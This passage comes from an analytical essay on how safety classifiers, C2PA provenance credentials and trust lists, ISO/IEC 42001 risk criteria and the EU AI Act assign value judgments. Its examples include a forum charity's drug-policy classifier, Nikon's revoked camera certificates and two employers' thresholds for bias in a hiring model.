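Accuracy is harder to judge. OpenAI tested the model against several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if every verdict matched the labels OpenAI treated as correct. The larger version got about 46% of items right and the smaller about 44%, against about 43% for GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading general model. These scores understate the model's accuracy on any single policy. If each item involved five policies and the errors were independent, 46% would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy, since 0.86 to the fifth power is about 0.47. OpenAI also acknowledged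 that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples for one policy can still do better. General models have improved a great deal since then, so the figures describe an early version of the idea.

A neutral classifier would need to be roughly equally accurate across policies, which a single average cannot show. Testing it on opposed policies would reveal more. Suppose policy A forbids 100 messages that policy B allows. A classifier that followed the text would block all of them under A and none under B. If it instead blocks 90 under A and 30 under B, it makes 10 mistakes under A and 30 under B. Someone who wants the permissive policy then gets three times as many errors, probably because the model applies a built-in idea of harm that conflicts with the policy's text.

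Even an accurate classifier has to interpret unclear words. A charity that advises people who take drugs might have this policy: "Allow information that makes drug use safer. Block encouragement to use drugs." Somebody posts, "If it's your first time, take half and wait two hours." A nurse might read this as safety advice, and a worried parent as an invitation. The policy doesn't settle which reading is right, so the model decides based on what it learned in training at OpenAI.

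The charity can add a sentence about doses, and the model should then follow it. This gives it much more control than the newspaper, which cannot add a category to the IETF's vocabulary. But the charity can correct only the misreadings it notices, and a classifier that handles a million messages a day may classify thousands of doubtful ones before anybody looks. If the classifier blocks too much, the blocked posts are the ones the charity is least likely to notice.

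A moderator can read a sample of the model's written explanations to find the sentence in the policy that caused trouble, though the stated reasons may not match what produced the verdict. Users who download the model also have some control over how it interprets their policy. A charity that runs its own copy can keep the same version for years or retrain it on its own examples, whereas a company that offers a classifier as an online service can suddenly change how the classifier applies every customer's policy.

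Courts face the same difficulty with vague statutes, but they publish their reasons and the losing side can appeal. Someone whose post is removed from the charity's forum usually sees neither the policy nor the model's explanation. If they complain, they will probably hear from a charity volunteer who wrote the policy but did not choose how the model interpreted it.

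## C2PA provenance credentials: who decides what is trusted

A program can check a file's provenance credential without interpreting the content, whereas the charity's classifier has to interpret a post before it can allow or block it. The program reports whether the record of the file's history is intact, which could help readers deal with convincing fakes without putting anybody in charge of the truth. But it also reports whether the signer is trusted, and someone has to decide which signers to trust.

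### How a credential works

C2PA calls its credentials Content Credentials. Each one is a package of data, called a manifest, that is usually stored inside the file and has three parts. Assertions are statements about the file, such as when a camera took the picture or that someone cropped it. The claim lists those assertions and identifies the tool that assembled them. The claim signature is a digital signature on the claim, and it becomes invalid if anyone alters the claim.

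*C2PA Content Credentials Explained* (C2PA, 2025) counts 20 standard assertions, and developers can define others. Only two are compulsory. One records what the signer says happened to the file, with labels such as "created" or "edited". The other is the hard binding, which ties the manifest to the file using a hash, a short string that a program calculates from data and that changes if the data change. For a picture, the signing tool stores the picture's hash in the manifest. Anyone can recalculate the hash later, and if it differs from the stored one, the picture has changed since signing.

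The tool signs with a secret key and attaches a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for the key. A program called a validator then checks, in order, that the data are in the right format, that the signature and hash match, and that the certificate leads back to an authority on the trust list. A credential that passes all three checks is "trusted".

C2PA says that credentials "do not provide value judgments" about whether provenance data are true. Whether the data are true is a question of fact, but deciding how strict the trust list should be requires a value judgment. A lenient list admits signers whose tools forgers can abuse, while a strict one excludes honest signers who cannot produce the required evidence. Cryptography cannot settle how many honest signers to turn away to stop one more forger, just as tests of the melanoma software could not settle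 how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one cancer.

### One photograph, from camera to reader

Suppose the photographer of the flooded street uses a camera that supports C2PA. The camera's maker decides who gets a signing certificate and which optional details, such as time and location, the camera records in addition to the compulsory assertions. Canon (2026) designed its system for news organisations and introduced it for two camera models in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* also has a plan for individual photographers. Whether a freelancer can sign photos may therefore depend on which customers a manufacturer wants to serve.

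Sony's cameras can also check that the subject was a real, three-dimensional scene and not a flat picture on a screen. That deals with one of the picture editor's worries, but the C2PA format does not require this check, so two photographs can both be "trusted" even though only one camera checked for a screen.

When someone at the newspaper crops and brightens the picture, the editing software writes a new manifest that lists the changes and refers to the camera's version as an "ingredient". The newspaper can redact some details, such as a location that might endanger a source, but it cannot remove the record of an edit without invalidating the manifest or making a new claim. The software's developer largely decides how much detail to record about each edit.

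The reader also has to rely on the newspaper's software more than the chain of manifests suggests. According to C2PA's *FAQs*, fully verifying an ingredient, such as the original photograph, requires access to its data. Without that data, a reader can confirm only that the editing software checked the camera's credential when it used the picture.

The newspaper then posts the picture on a social media platform, which shrinks it. Shrinking changes the data, so the hash no longer matches. The platform could sign a new manifest recording the change, but C2PA cannot make it do so. C2PA says that platforms routinely remove or corrupt credentials.

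Its remedy is to keep a copy of the manifest in an online repository and find it through an invisible watermark or a fingerprint computed from the picture. The specification does not require this, and each repository's operator sets its own privacy policy. If the newspaper redacts the location from the published manifest, someone may still find it in an earlier copy.

Finally, the maker of the reader's app decides whether to show a picture's credential, how prominently and in what words. C2PA publishes design advice, but app makers don't have to follow it. To C2PA, "trusted" means that the signer's certificate leads back to a listed authority, but most readers will take it to mean that the picture is reliable. In October 2026 the British government announced a trial titled Government Communications' *Content Credentials*, promising in the subtitle to help with spotting "trusted government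 content". A valid credential could confirm that a video on a government account came from the government, but not that its figures were right.

### What a missing credential implies

Many readers will never see a credential on the flood picture, because a platform removed it or the photographer's phone never made one. In its C2PA harms modelling, which assesses how the format could hurt people, the coalition writes that a missing credential does not mean content is untrustworthy. Some people have good reasons not to use the tools.

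That advice becomes harder to follow as more people use the format. Suppose a picture desk receives 1,000 photographs of a protest, 900 genuine and 100 fake, and none of the fakes carries a trusted credential.

| Share of genuine photographs with a credential | Genuine photographs without one | Fakes without one | Chance that a photograph without one is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 810 | 100 | 11% |
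| 90% | 90 | 100 | 53% |

In the first situation, a desk learns almost nothing from a missing credential, because 10% of all the photographs were fake to begin with. In the second, the desk would be sensible to treat a missing credential as a warning, even though the specification is the same. The 90 honest photographers who now look suspicious probably include people with old phones and people hiding from the police.

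Kaye and Dixon (2025), in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a review for the nonprofit World Privacy Forum, reach a similar conclusion without a calculation. They write that C2PA contains a trust model even though it does not set out to determine whether content is trustworthy, and that missing C2PA metadata can count against a file. The review describes how the system is designed to work, so it does not establish how often editors or platforms hold missing metadata against a file.

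### Who runs the trust list

The official list dates from version 2.0 of the specification, published in January 2024. Before C2PA had a formal programme behind the official list, developers used an interim one. Until the end of 2025, a developer could buy a certificate from any authority and ask for it to be added to the interim list, according to *Getting a signing certificate* by the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes the format.

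C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026. To get onto the official list, a certificate authority must now meet C2PA's Certificate Policy. It may then issue signing certificates only to products that have passed C2PA's conformance programme. C2PA publishes lists of both the authorities and the approved products.

C2PA's Steering Committee governs the programme, and a task force runs it day to day. In September 2025 the committee had 11 members, drawn from a coalition of more than 300 organisations and individuals. Its founding members were Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic, which makes image-verification tools, and C2PA has since announced that Amazon and Meta joined. Sony, a camera maker, co-chairs the committee and so helps govern the body that approves its competitors' cameras.

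A 2025 copy of the membership agreement from the Joint Development Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that houses C2PA, sets out the committee's rules. The committee tries to reach consensus and otherwise needs the votes of three-quarters of the members who have attended regularly. If all 11 have, a contested decision needs nine votes, so three members can block it. Full members pay sponsorship fees. Organisations can also join as "contributors", who have no seat on the committee and no part in decisions that need a three-quarters vote.

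### Getting on the list, and getting off it

A company that wants its camera or app to sign trusted credentials goes through five steps: an expression of interest, a legal agreement, an intake form, an assessment and an update to the list (Perry and Scouten, 2025, *C2PA & CAWG*). The applicant has to describe how its product creates and stores keys and how it resists tampering and misuse. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* lists two assurance levels, and the signing certificate records which one applies, so a validator can distinguish a well-protected camera from a simple app.

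These are mostly security criteria, and there are good reasons for them. If an app leaves its key where others can copy it, they can use it to sign fakes. C2PA does not assess the politics or accuracy of a product's users, and its documents describe the programme as unbiased.

However, the evidence behind an approval was thin when the programme opened in June 2025, because applicants vouched for their own compliance. Scott Perry, a consultant who helped to design the programme, had said shortly before that "we don't have the mechanisms in place" to hold organisations to the specification, according to *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025) from Trust over IP (ToIP), an industry group that develops rules for digital trust. Perry's slides from November 2025 listed independent checks and two further assurance levels for the second quarter of 2026, with a question mark.

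The cost of trusted status is harder to determine. The specification is free to use and applicants do not have to join C2PA, but certificate authorities set their own prices, and in 2025 the programme was planning fees of its own. DigiCert (2026), which sells certificates, warns developers that the free open-source tools are not enough for trusted status, because the product must also pass the technical evaluation and the applicant must complete the legal steps.

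Leo Grove, who heads another certificate company, SSL.com, acknowledges the effect on small developers in *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates*. He writes that every added layer of rigour adds cost, and that many of the teams doing inventive work on provenance are short of money. His company now gives approved products a free certificate for a year at the lower assurance level. Grove is advertising a service, but he had little commercial reason to exaggerate the barrier to his own market. The offer starts only after a developer has passed the programme, so it does not pay for the security paperwork or for a lawyer to read the agreement.

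C2PA can revoke an entry on either list. Its agreements with applicants include mediation and dispute resolution, and its membership agreement allows written appeals against Steering Committee decisions. The chairperson and the same committee consider those appeals "in good faith". A rejected company has some recourse, but its appeal may go to the people who made the decision, some of whom work for its competitors.

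Photographers are in a weaker position because C2PA's agreements are with companies. If C2PA removed an app from the list, new pictures taken with it might no longer count as trusted, and the photographers would have no contract under which to object. They could complain to the app's developer, unless it had gone out of business.

### Nikon revokes its certificates

On 27 August 2025 Nikon released software for its Z6 III camera that included its first C2PA service, aimed mainly at media organisations and creators who need a high level of trust in their work. Users applied online for a certificate and loaded it onto the camera. Within about a week the photographer Adam Horshack found a way to misuse the service, and Nikon suspended it, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025).

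The flaw was in the multiple-exposure mode, which combines several shots into one picture. Horshack first used it to get a signature on a photograph taken with a camera that had no certificate. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that he then made an AI-generated image of a pug flying an aeroplane, converted it to Nikon's own file format, and used the same mode to make his Z6 III sign an exact copy.

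C2PA's FAQs state that faking credentials "would require breaking current cryptographic standards", but Horshack broke none. The signature on the pug image was genuine, and the hash matched. The camera's rule about which images it could sign as its own failed, and that rule was in Nikon's software, outside the cryptography.

Nikon then told registered users by email that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch, and that credentials on images they had already signed could no longer serve as proof of provenance. Since the signatures alone could not distinguish an honest photograph from a forged one, Nikon had to reject all of them or none. Rejecting them all protected viewers, but honest photographers lost the proof of provenance for their pictures. That was probably the right decision for a service only days old, but it would have been much harder to make after five years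 of press photographs.

After the suspension, cameras that already had certificates could go on signing until their owners connected them to Nikon's online service, which deleted the certificate. The revocation also had little effect for many viewers because, as PetaPixel reports, the available validation tools did not check for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack forced them to check, his fakes failed validation. He asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source checking program, to turn the check on by default. He thought Nikon had done everything it could.

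Checking whether a certificate has been revoked usually means contacting the certificate authority over the internet, which is slow, can fail, and can reveal that someone is examining that certificate. But because this check was off by default, Nikon's decision in September 2025 to revoke its certificates protected viewers only if the developers of their verification software had chosen to turn it on. C2PA recommends that tools record a certificate's status when they sign, but does not require it.

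The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* explains that a trusted timestamp lets a validator accept a signature made while the certificate was valid, even if the issuer revoked the certificate later. This is a sensible way to preserve old photographs when a certificate expires or a thief steals a key. But the same rule would also accept fakes made through a flaw like Nikon's, which let forgers sign images while the certificates were still valid. C2PA's engineers therefore had to favour either preserving honest pictures or rejecting fakes when they wrote the rule.

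### Where identity went

The early C2PA specification let people and organisations sign for themselves. Version 1.3 based trust on the identity of the "actor" whose key signed the claim. The actor could be a person or a device, and could use a pseudonym or stay anonymous. Version 2.0 based trust on the tool instead. Only hardware or software can now sign the main claim, and it signs on its own behalf.

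C2PA cites privacy as its reason for leaving personal attribution out of the core. Asking everyone for a name could endanger a photographer at a protest. But an editor who has worked with a photographer for 20 years might reasonably want to trust a picture because that photographer signed it, whatever app they used. The change closed off that policy, because a signature under the current core specification identifies the app. Hydra's designers faced a similar trade-off when they left ownership out of the kernel and had nobody to bill for storage.

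Work on identity moved to the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), which formed in early 2024 and is now part of the Decentralized Identity Foundation. Its main specification, *Identity Assertion*, lets a person or organisation add a second signature to a manifest, covering whichever assertions they choose. A news organisation can sign with its own certificate. An individual can ask a company such as Adobe to confirm that they control certain social media accounts or a website, and the company signs on their behalf. CAWG also maintains an assertion for permissions on AI training, so it is working on some of the same questions as the IETF group.

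Adding a name is optional, but Kaye and Dixon warn that products built on the specification could override its privacy guidance in practice. Mike Masnick's August 2026 Techdirt article, *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, describes a hypothetical case from the human rights organisation WITNESS. A documentary maker's distributors require her to use C2PA-enabled software, which asks for her name, email address and country when she installs it. She later wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously. C2PA advises developers to get a creator's consent before collecting such data, so the scenario depends on a software company ignoring that advice, which is not binding.

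Perry and Scouten describe a safer design that CAWG has discussed, which would create a separate key for each file. The film-maker could then later prove that she made one recording without revealing what else she had made.

Once people can attach names to content, someone has to check those names, so a second trust list now exists alongside C2PA's. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, keeps a list of verified news publishers. Under the policy it updated on 2 November 2026, a publisher needs a credential from IPTC and, in most cases, a certificate from one of five named authorities. Those authorities must confirm that the publisher is a real organisation registered in a supported jurisdiction. IPTC describes these requirements in the policy as "potentially restrictive" during the early phase.

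That rule makes it hard to impersonate the BBC. It also excludes an underground newspaper whose government would never register it, and which may have a greater need than the BBC to prove that its pictures are authentic. IPTC removes a publisher's certificate from its list only in exceptional circumstances, such as when it was added by mistake, and keeps it listed even after it expires. But the authority that issued the certificate can revoke it under its own policies, and IPTC warns validators not to trust a revoked certificate just because it is on the list.

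### What C2PA's own reviewers warned about

C2PA's documents are unusually frank about the harm its format could do. A task force on threats and harms compiled a table of possible harms with input from outside groups, including people likely to suffer them. In the table, C2PA (2024) admits that niche and open-source tools serving particular communities "may face obstacles" in joining the trust list. It also anticipates an "implied falsehood" around media without credentials, the use of repositories to track dissidents, and automated systems that misread credentials and leave people with no way to appeal.

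The harms modelling adds that small organisations wanting to sign their own pictures have faced higher barriers since version 2.0, and that signing tools will probably not run in pirated software, which many people in poorer countries rely on. It also warns that if jurors come to expect credentials, courts may ask more of witnesses who filmed abuse on an ordinary phone.

One way to judge such documents, described in the previous discussion of rights review, is to look for objections that changed the mechanism. The results here are mixed. The table lists version 2.0's ban on explicit personal information in certain core assertions as a protection against several of the privacy harms, and that ban changed the format itself. The documents do not establish that the reviewers caused the change, but privacy was C2PA's stated reason for taking identity out of the core.

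But version 2.0 also required signing tools to trace back to the trust list, which created the barrier that the reviewers then described. The remedies in the table are mostly statements of intent, such as cooperating with others to promote a "diverse C2PA ecosystem" and encouraging simple products for a range of settings. None of them makes it easier for a community's open-source app to get through the conformance programme. The reviewers documented the exclusion of small developers, but the people who ran the programme decided how much of it to accept.

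### C2PA's defence

C2PA most often answers these worries by saying that using the format is voluntary, and its documents repeatedly call the specification "open, global and opt-in". This is a good answer for a hobbyist who can ignore credentials, but a weaker one for a film-maker whose distributors insist on them. C2PA itself lists the risk that platforms will rank signed content higher, which would make participation compulsory in practice. Laws that require AI-generated content to be marked reduce the choice further.

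Anyone can keep a trust list other than C2PA's. *trust lists*, a draft design note, treats lists for particular fields as outside C2PA's scope and leaves each validator responsible for choosing which of them to trust. IPTC's list shows that a well-organised industry can keep its own. But conforming validators must consult C2PA's list, so a reader who relies on it need do nothing, while a reader who prefers a list kept by a network of community radio stations has to find software that supports it or add the list by hand. Few readers will do so, which means the mechanism favours C2PA's list even though it can support both.

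C2PA's documents most strongly support the defence that the coalition has declined to rule on truth. If it judged whether pictures were honest, a committee dominated by technology companies would be deciding which accounts of a war or an election to believe. Keeping a list of secure tools gives it much less power. The list is also less useful to readers, because a liar can produce a trusted picture by using an approved camera, while an honest witness whose app isn't approved has no way to do so.

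C2PA could change the present arrangement without creating a body to judge whether photographs are true. It could keep its security criteria and still let photographers contest the removal of a tool they depend on, or give contributors such as community media a vote on the entry rules.

| Decision | Who now makes it | What an objector can do |
|---|---|---|
| What a camera records beyond the minimum | The manufacturer, and the photographer if there is a setting | Change the setting or the camera |
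| Which tools count as trusted | C2PA's conformance programme | Use the contract's dispute procedure, if the objector is an applicant |
| Whether a revoked certificate still passes | The developer of the checking software | Override the default or ask for a new one |
| Whether a credential survives an upload | The platform | Publish elsewhere |
| Which publishers' names count as verified | A list-keeper such as IPTC | Apply, or persuade validators to use another list |
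| What a missing credential means | The editor, the platform's ranking system or the reader | Often nothing, because they may never find out |

Some choices remain in the specification. C2PA's engineers still decide that tools rather than people sign the main claim, that resizing a picture breaks its binding, and that conforming validators must consult one particular list. They also chose the word "trusted" for the result of that last check. "Listed" would have been more accurate and less likely to make readers mistake a security approval for a judgment about the photograph.

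## ISO/IEC 42001: who sets the acceptable level of risk

A firm that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate sets the most important criterion itself, by deciding which risks are acceptable. This gives it more freedom than a camera maker, which must meet C2PA's own security criteria to get on C2PA's trust list.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management-system standard, so it sets no minimum for how well a firm's AI products perform. Any organisation that makes or uses AI can adopt it, and an annex lists health, defence and employment among the sectors where it might apply. India has adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024).

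### From the AI policy to the audit

Clause 5.2 requires top management to write an AI policy that suits the organisation's purpose, provides a framework for setting objectives, and commits to meeting applicable requirements and to keep improving the management system. Annex B's guidance adds that the policy should reflect business strategy and the amount of risk the organisation "is willing to pursue or retain". Organisations as different as a weapons maker and a children's charity could both write a policy that qualifies.

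The organisation also has to identify its interested parties, which include anyone its decisions affect. If an employer uses AI to screen job applications, a rejected applicant is therefore an interested party. But clause 4.2 lets the employer decide which of the applicant's requirements its management system will address.

Clause 6.1.1 then tells the organisation to set risk criteria, the thresholds by which it decides whether a risk is acceptable. No clause limits where it may set them, though a note refers readers to two other ISO/IEC documents for advice. The criteria feed into the rest of the process:

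1. In the risk assessment (6.1.2), the organisation identifies risks that would help or hinder its AI objectives. It estimates their consequences for itself, for individuals and for societies, judges their likelihood where it can, and compares the results with its criteria.
2. In the impact assessment (6.1.4), it works out what the system's intended use and foreseeable misuse could do to individuals, groups and societies. It must consider these results in the risk assessment.
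3. In risk treatment (6.1.3), it chooses measures to deal with the risks and checks them against the 38 controls in Annex A. It writes a "statement of applicability" that justifies including or excluding controls, and designated managers approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains.
4. In the internal audit (9.2), it checks the management system against the standard and against its own requirements.

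The Annex A controls mostly require a process or a document. One requires the organisation to define data quality requirements and ensure its data meet them. The standard defines data quality as data meeting "the organization's data requirements for a specific context", so the organisation sets the criteria for judging its own data. The draft AI Act, by contrast, required representative data, though Veale found that it left open how representative the data must be.

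### What a certificate attests

A certificate means that an outside body examined the management system and found that it met the standard's requirements. In *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, written for privacy professionals, Davies calls the standard "light on detail" and advises firms to use a certifier registered with their national accreditation body.

The certificate does not show that any product is safe or accurate, or that the firm's risk criteria are sensible. Davies warns that it is no substitute for complying with local law. The certificate may not cover all of the firm's AI systems, because under clause 4.3 the firm sets the boundaries of its own management system.

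Auditors can still refuse a certificate if a firm has no risk criteria, ignores the ones it has, skips the impact assessment or leaves out a control without explaining why. A firm with a policy of never considering how its AI affects other people cannot meet clause 6.1.4. The standard therefore embeds one modest value, that an organisation should find out how its systems affect people, but it does not set how much harm the organisation may accept.

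### One hiring model, two employers

Suppose a supermarket chain and a bank buy the same AI model for screening job applications. Both test it on 1,000 qualified applicants from each of two groups. The model wrongly rejects 30 people (3%) in the first group and 10 (1%) in the second, a gap of two percentage points.

| | Supermarket | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap its criteria accept | 5 points | 1 point |
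| Measured gap | 2 points | 2 points |
| Result under its own criteria | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| What it does | Managers accept the remaining risk | Recruiters reread borderline rejections |
| Qualified applicants wrongly rejected afterwards | 30 and 10 | 16 and 8 |
| Can it earn a certificate? | Yes | Yes |

Both employers set criteria, tested the model, compared the results with the criteria and acted on the outcome. An auditor who checked these steps would have no reason to fail either employer.

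In each case the employer's managers made the value choice. The supermarket's managers decided that qualified applicants from one group could face a risk of wrongful rejection up to five percentage points higher than qualified applicants from the other. The bank's managers decided it was worth paying recruiters to close a much smaller gap. The committee that wrote ISO/IEC 42001 chose neither figure, and the auditor had no authority to replace one with the other. The applicants had no say, although they are interested parties.

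The supermarket's loose criterion also affects its choice of controls. One control in Annex A gives outsiders a way to report harm from an AI system, and a rejected applicant might need it. A firm may exclude a control that it finds unnecessary in its risk assessment. The supermarket rated the gap as acceptable in its assessment, so it could cite that rating as a reason to leave the control out.

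Firms that promise more may even find it harder to earn a certificate. The risk assessment has to align with the AI policy, so if the supermarket's policy promised equal treatment for all applicants, an auditor could ask how a five-point gap fits that promise. A vaguer policy would not raise that question. The bank has to correct a gap that its competitor can ignore, and an auditor could fault it for failing to.

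The bank's criterion is stricter, but it still leaves plenty undecided. The bank could have met it by making the model reject more qualified people from the second group. With 30 wrongful rejections in the first group and 22 in the second, the gap is 0.8 points, the same as the recruiters', but 52 qualified people lose out instead of 24. The model is also three times as likely to reject a qualified applicant from the first group as one from the second, which sounds much worse than a gap of two points, so a firm that wrote its criterion as a ratio might have rejected the model.

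### What counts as a risk

ISO 31000, ISO's general standard on risk management, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". ISO/IEC 42001 shortens this to "effect of uncertainty", where an effect can be good or bad. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and its rules for high-risk systems aim to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

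Clause 6.1.2 also refers to the organisation's objectives, requiring it to identify the risks that help or hinder them. Suppose the supermarket's objective for its hiring model is to fill vacancies within ten days. If it has many more good applicants than vacancies, wrongly rejecting 30 of them will not slow hiring, so a search for threats to that objective could miss these rejections entirely. Faster hiring would count as a risk worth pursuing. Under the Act's definition, whether an unfair rejection is a harm does not depend on how fast the supermarket hires.

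This is an embedded value, because the standard's default method starts from what the organisation wants. But two provisions weaken it. The impact assessment has to cover consequences for individuals, even those that don't affect the firm's objectives, so the 30 applicants should appear there, though the supermarket then only has to "consider" the effects on them. A note to clause 6.1.1 also lets an organisation adopt another definition of risk, such as the harm-based one in ISO/IEC Guide 51, used by writers of safety standards. A conscientious employer could therefore run its system much as the AI Act intends and still be certified.

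The standard is more rigid about who decides. The same note makes it the organisation's role to "adopt a vision of risk adapted to its context". Under ISO/IEC 42001, a firm may choose its definition of risk, its thresholds and most of its controls, but it cannot give its applicants, its workers or a public body the final say on those choices, because its own managers must still approve the remaining risk.

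### Why the Commission turned it down

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. ISO/IEC 42001 was an obvious candidate for the supporting standard, but the European Commission assessed it and ruled it unsuitable. Replying to an inquiry opened in September 2025 by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said it had found "foundational differences" between the standard and the Act, both in how they understood risk and in what their management systems were for. The Commission's *General FAQ* on standards gives this mismatch as the reason for requesting a new standard, EN 18286. According to adamleonsmith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, a draft of the new standard equates quality with compliance with the Act.

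Staff at the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house research service, had made the same objection in a 2024 brief that gives their own views. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* argues that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas standards for the Act should protect individuals. It also objects that international standards often focus on organisations, while the Act regulates products. It still suggests that a European standard could refer to some clauses of ISO/IEC 42001.

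The objection about risk is less damaging than "foundational" suggests, since a firm can choose a harm-based definition and has to assess effects on people anyway. The objection about purpose is stronger. Article 17 applies to providers, which in the hiring example means the maker of the model, not the supermarket or the bank. If the Commission had accepted ISO/IEC 42001, the maker could have set its own five-point criterion, followed the standard and gained a presumption of conformity for its quality management. That would have given legal weight to a procedure built around thresholds the maker chose, though the presumption would not have covered the Act's separate requirements on data or accuracy.

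The EU can reject ISO/IEC 42001 and still leave providers to choose between five points and one. The JRC doubted that standards could prescribe accuracy thresholds for every high-risk system, and wanted them to give providers criteria for choosing thresholds. The Act also expects providers to judge whether the remaining risks are acceptable. The main difference from ISO/IEC 42001 is that the Act requires a provider to judge those risks by their effect on people, and an authority can dispute its judgement.

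### Ethics in documents without requirements

The ISO/IEC documents most relevant to the hiring model are technical reports. These contain information and advice but no requirements, so an auditor cannot cite one as grounds for refusing a certificate. TR 24368 gives an overview of ethical and societal concerns about AI, and TR 24027 covers bias in AI systems. ISO/IEC 42001 lists both in its bibliography and mentions TR 24368 in a note to its guidance on societal impacts.

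*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey et al., 2025) concludes that two problems together confine issues of fundamental rights and ethics to technical reports. The rules of ISO/IEC and the European standards bodies prohibit their standards from addressing legal compliance, in case this creates barriers to trade. Critics also doubt that standards committees have the democratic legitimacy to settle questions of rights.

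ISO/IEC 42001 does require an assessment of effects on people (clause 6.1.4), and its Annex B lists fairness and human rights among the areas to consider. But Annex B is guidance, and an organisation does not have to justify leaving any of it out. The supermarket could therefore read both technical reports, disagree with every recommendation and keep its certificate. A committee with doubtful authority over questions of rights has good reason to confine itself to advice.

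### A dispute over which topics to mention

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published a comparable document, the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0*, in 2023. It is voluntary and prescribes no risk tolerance, so here too the supermarket could accept a gap of five points and the bank only one. Its core text makes an organisation's executives responsible for decisions about AI risk, much as ISO/IEC 42001 does.

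The framework has nevertheless become politically disputed. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In July 2026 NIST's online core text still included guidance that organisations prioritise diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in their workforce when managing AI risk. That August, NIST still described the revision as "in progress" on its web page for the *AI Risk Management Framework*, and the revised version does not appear to have come out by early December 2026.

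The White House had a reasonable case for calling the passage on the workforce partisan. It sets priorities for an organisation, and a firm that opposes such programmes cannot follow it. The references to misinformation and climate change are different, because mentioning a possible harm does not oblige anyone to accept or reject a particular amount of it. After the deletion, a firm could still check for misinformation, but it would have to remember to do so without a prompt, and a small firm that uses the framework as a checklist probably would not.

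An elected government gave the instruction openly, which partly meets Nottingham's concern about legitimacy. But the plan overrode wording that more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government had helped develop over 18 months.

ISO/IEC 42001 includes two of the three disputed topics. Clause 4.1 states that "The organization shall determine whether climate change is a relevant issue," though a firm can meet this requirement by deciding that it is not. The guidance on societal impacts gives misinformation as an example. After the revision, an American firm with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would still have to consider whether climate change is relevant, even though its own government wanted to remove the topic from the NIST framework. Neither document sets any thresholds, but people disagree about their contents because the topics listed affect what firms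 look for.

### The case for letting firms choose

Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 can extend Veale's complaint about applying a single rule to very different systems, and argue that one threshold for every sector and country would be wrong almost everywhere. A five-point gap might be tolerable in software that recommends training videos to staff but not in software that decides who sees a doctor. Davies thinks the standard's neutrality between jurisdictions suits multinational firms that want one system for the whole group, and a fixed threshold would make that difficult wherever local law required a different one.

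Sampling error also makes a single threshold hard to apply. With 1,000 qualified applicants in each group, observed error rates of 3% and 1% imply a true gap of about 0.8 to 3.2 points at 95% confidence, so the bank could not be sure that the model's gap was above its one-point limit. With 100 applicants in each group, the margin of error would be roughly four points either way, and a small employer could not tell whether it met a one-point limit. A committee that set a threshold for everybody would also have to say how many people to test, and many firms would never have enough applicants.

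These are good arguments against a universal number, but they do not show that each firm should choose its own. A regulator could set a threshold for hiring alone, as American employment officials did with the four-fifths rule, or a trade union could negotiate one. ISO/IEC 42001 allows for this because it requires an organisation to commit to meeting applicable requirements, including the law. The supermarket's criteria therefore have to respect any limit a legislature has set on unequal hiring, and its managers' choice stands only where there is no such limit.

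The other defence is that the standard makes firms record their choice. Without it, the supermarket might never have measured the gap, and its managers could later deny knowing about it. To earn the certificate, the supermarket had to write criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, keep records of the assessment, and have a designated manager accept the remaining risk. A court that obtained those records could see who decided. The requirement could also change the decision, since managers may hesitate to sign a document that permits a five-point gap.

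How much this helps applicants depends on who can read the record. The standard requires firms to make their AI policy available to interested parties only "as appropriate", and lets them share the results of their impact assessments with those they consider relevant. It does not require them to publish their risk criteria. Without choosing a threshold itself, a committee could require certified firms to publish the criteria that apply to decisions about individuals. Applicants and newspapers could then compare the supermarket with the bank. Firms would object that the figures might attract lawsuits, but the record would be useful largely because firms would expect to have to defend their thresholds in public.

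### What early adopters report

Adams's *Lessons from businesses on using ISO/IEC 42001* describes what some early adopters told the British Standards Institution (BSI). Some had set up committees to assess AI risks, and many were piloting their systems before releasing them to the public. They worried about bias, AI output that sounds factual but is nonsense, and staff trusting results without checking them. They also worried about who owned their data and whether employees might leak commercial secrets into a chatbot.

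Respondents' answers about the acceptable level of risk fit the hiring example. They thought that controls should reflect the organisation's risk appetite without stifling innovation, and that some AI systems would need no controls. Many had yet to introduce the controls they planned. Firms that already followed ISO's standards for information security or quality suggested updating their existing controls, which would cost much less than writing new ones. Few had set up new monitoring, and some checked their AI systems only ad hoc.

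BSI sells standards and certification, so Adams had little reason to exaggerate these gaps. But the post gives no figures and does not compare adopters with other firms, so it cannot show whether certified firms accept less risk. Firms that pilot their systems or form risk committees may have done so before they heard of the standard. A researcher would need to know a firm's thresholds before and after certification, and the standard allows the firm to keep both private.

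## European harmonised standards: rights questions in technical committees

The AI Act measures risk by the harm to people, but someone still has to decide how much risk to accept. In the earlier hiring example, the model's rate of wrongful rejections differed by two percentage points between two groups. Suppose its maker, the provider under the Act, has done what it reasonably can to reduce the gap, and the gap remains. The Act calls the risk left after such measures residual risk, and deciding whether two points is too much is a value choice.

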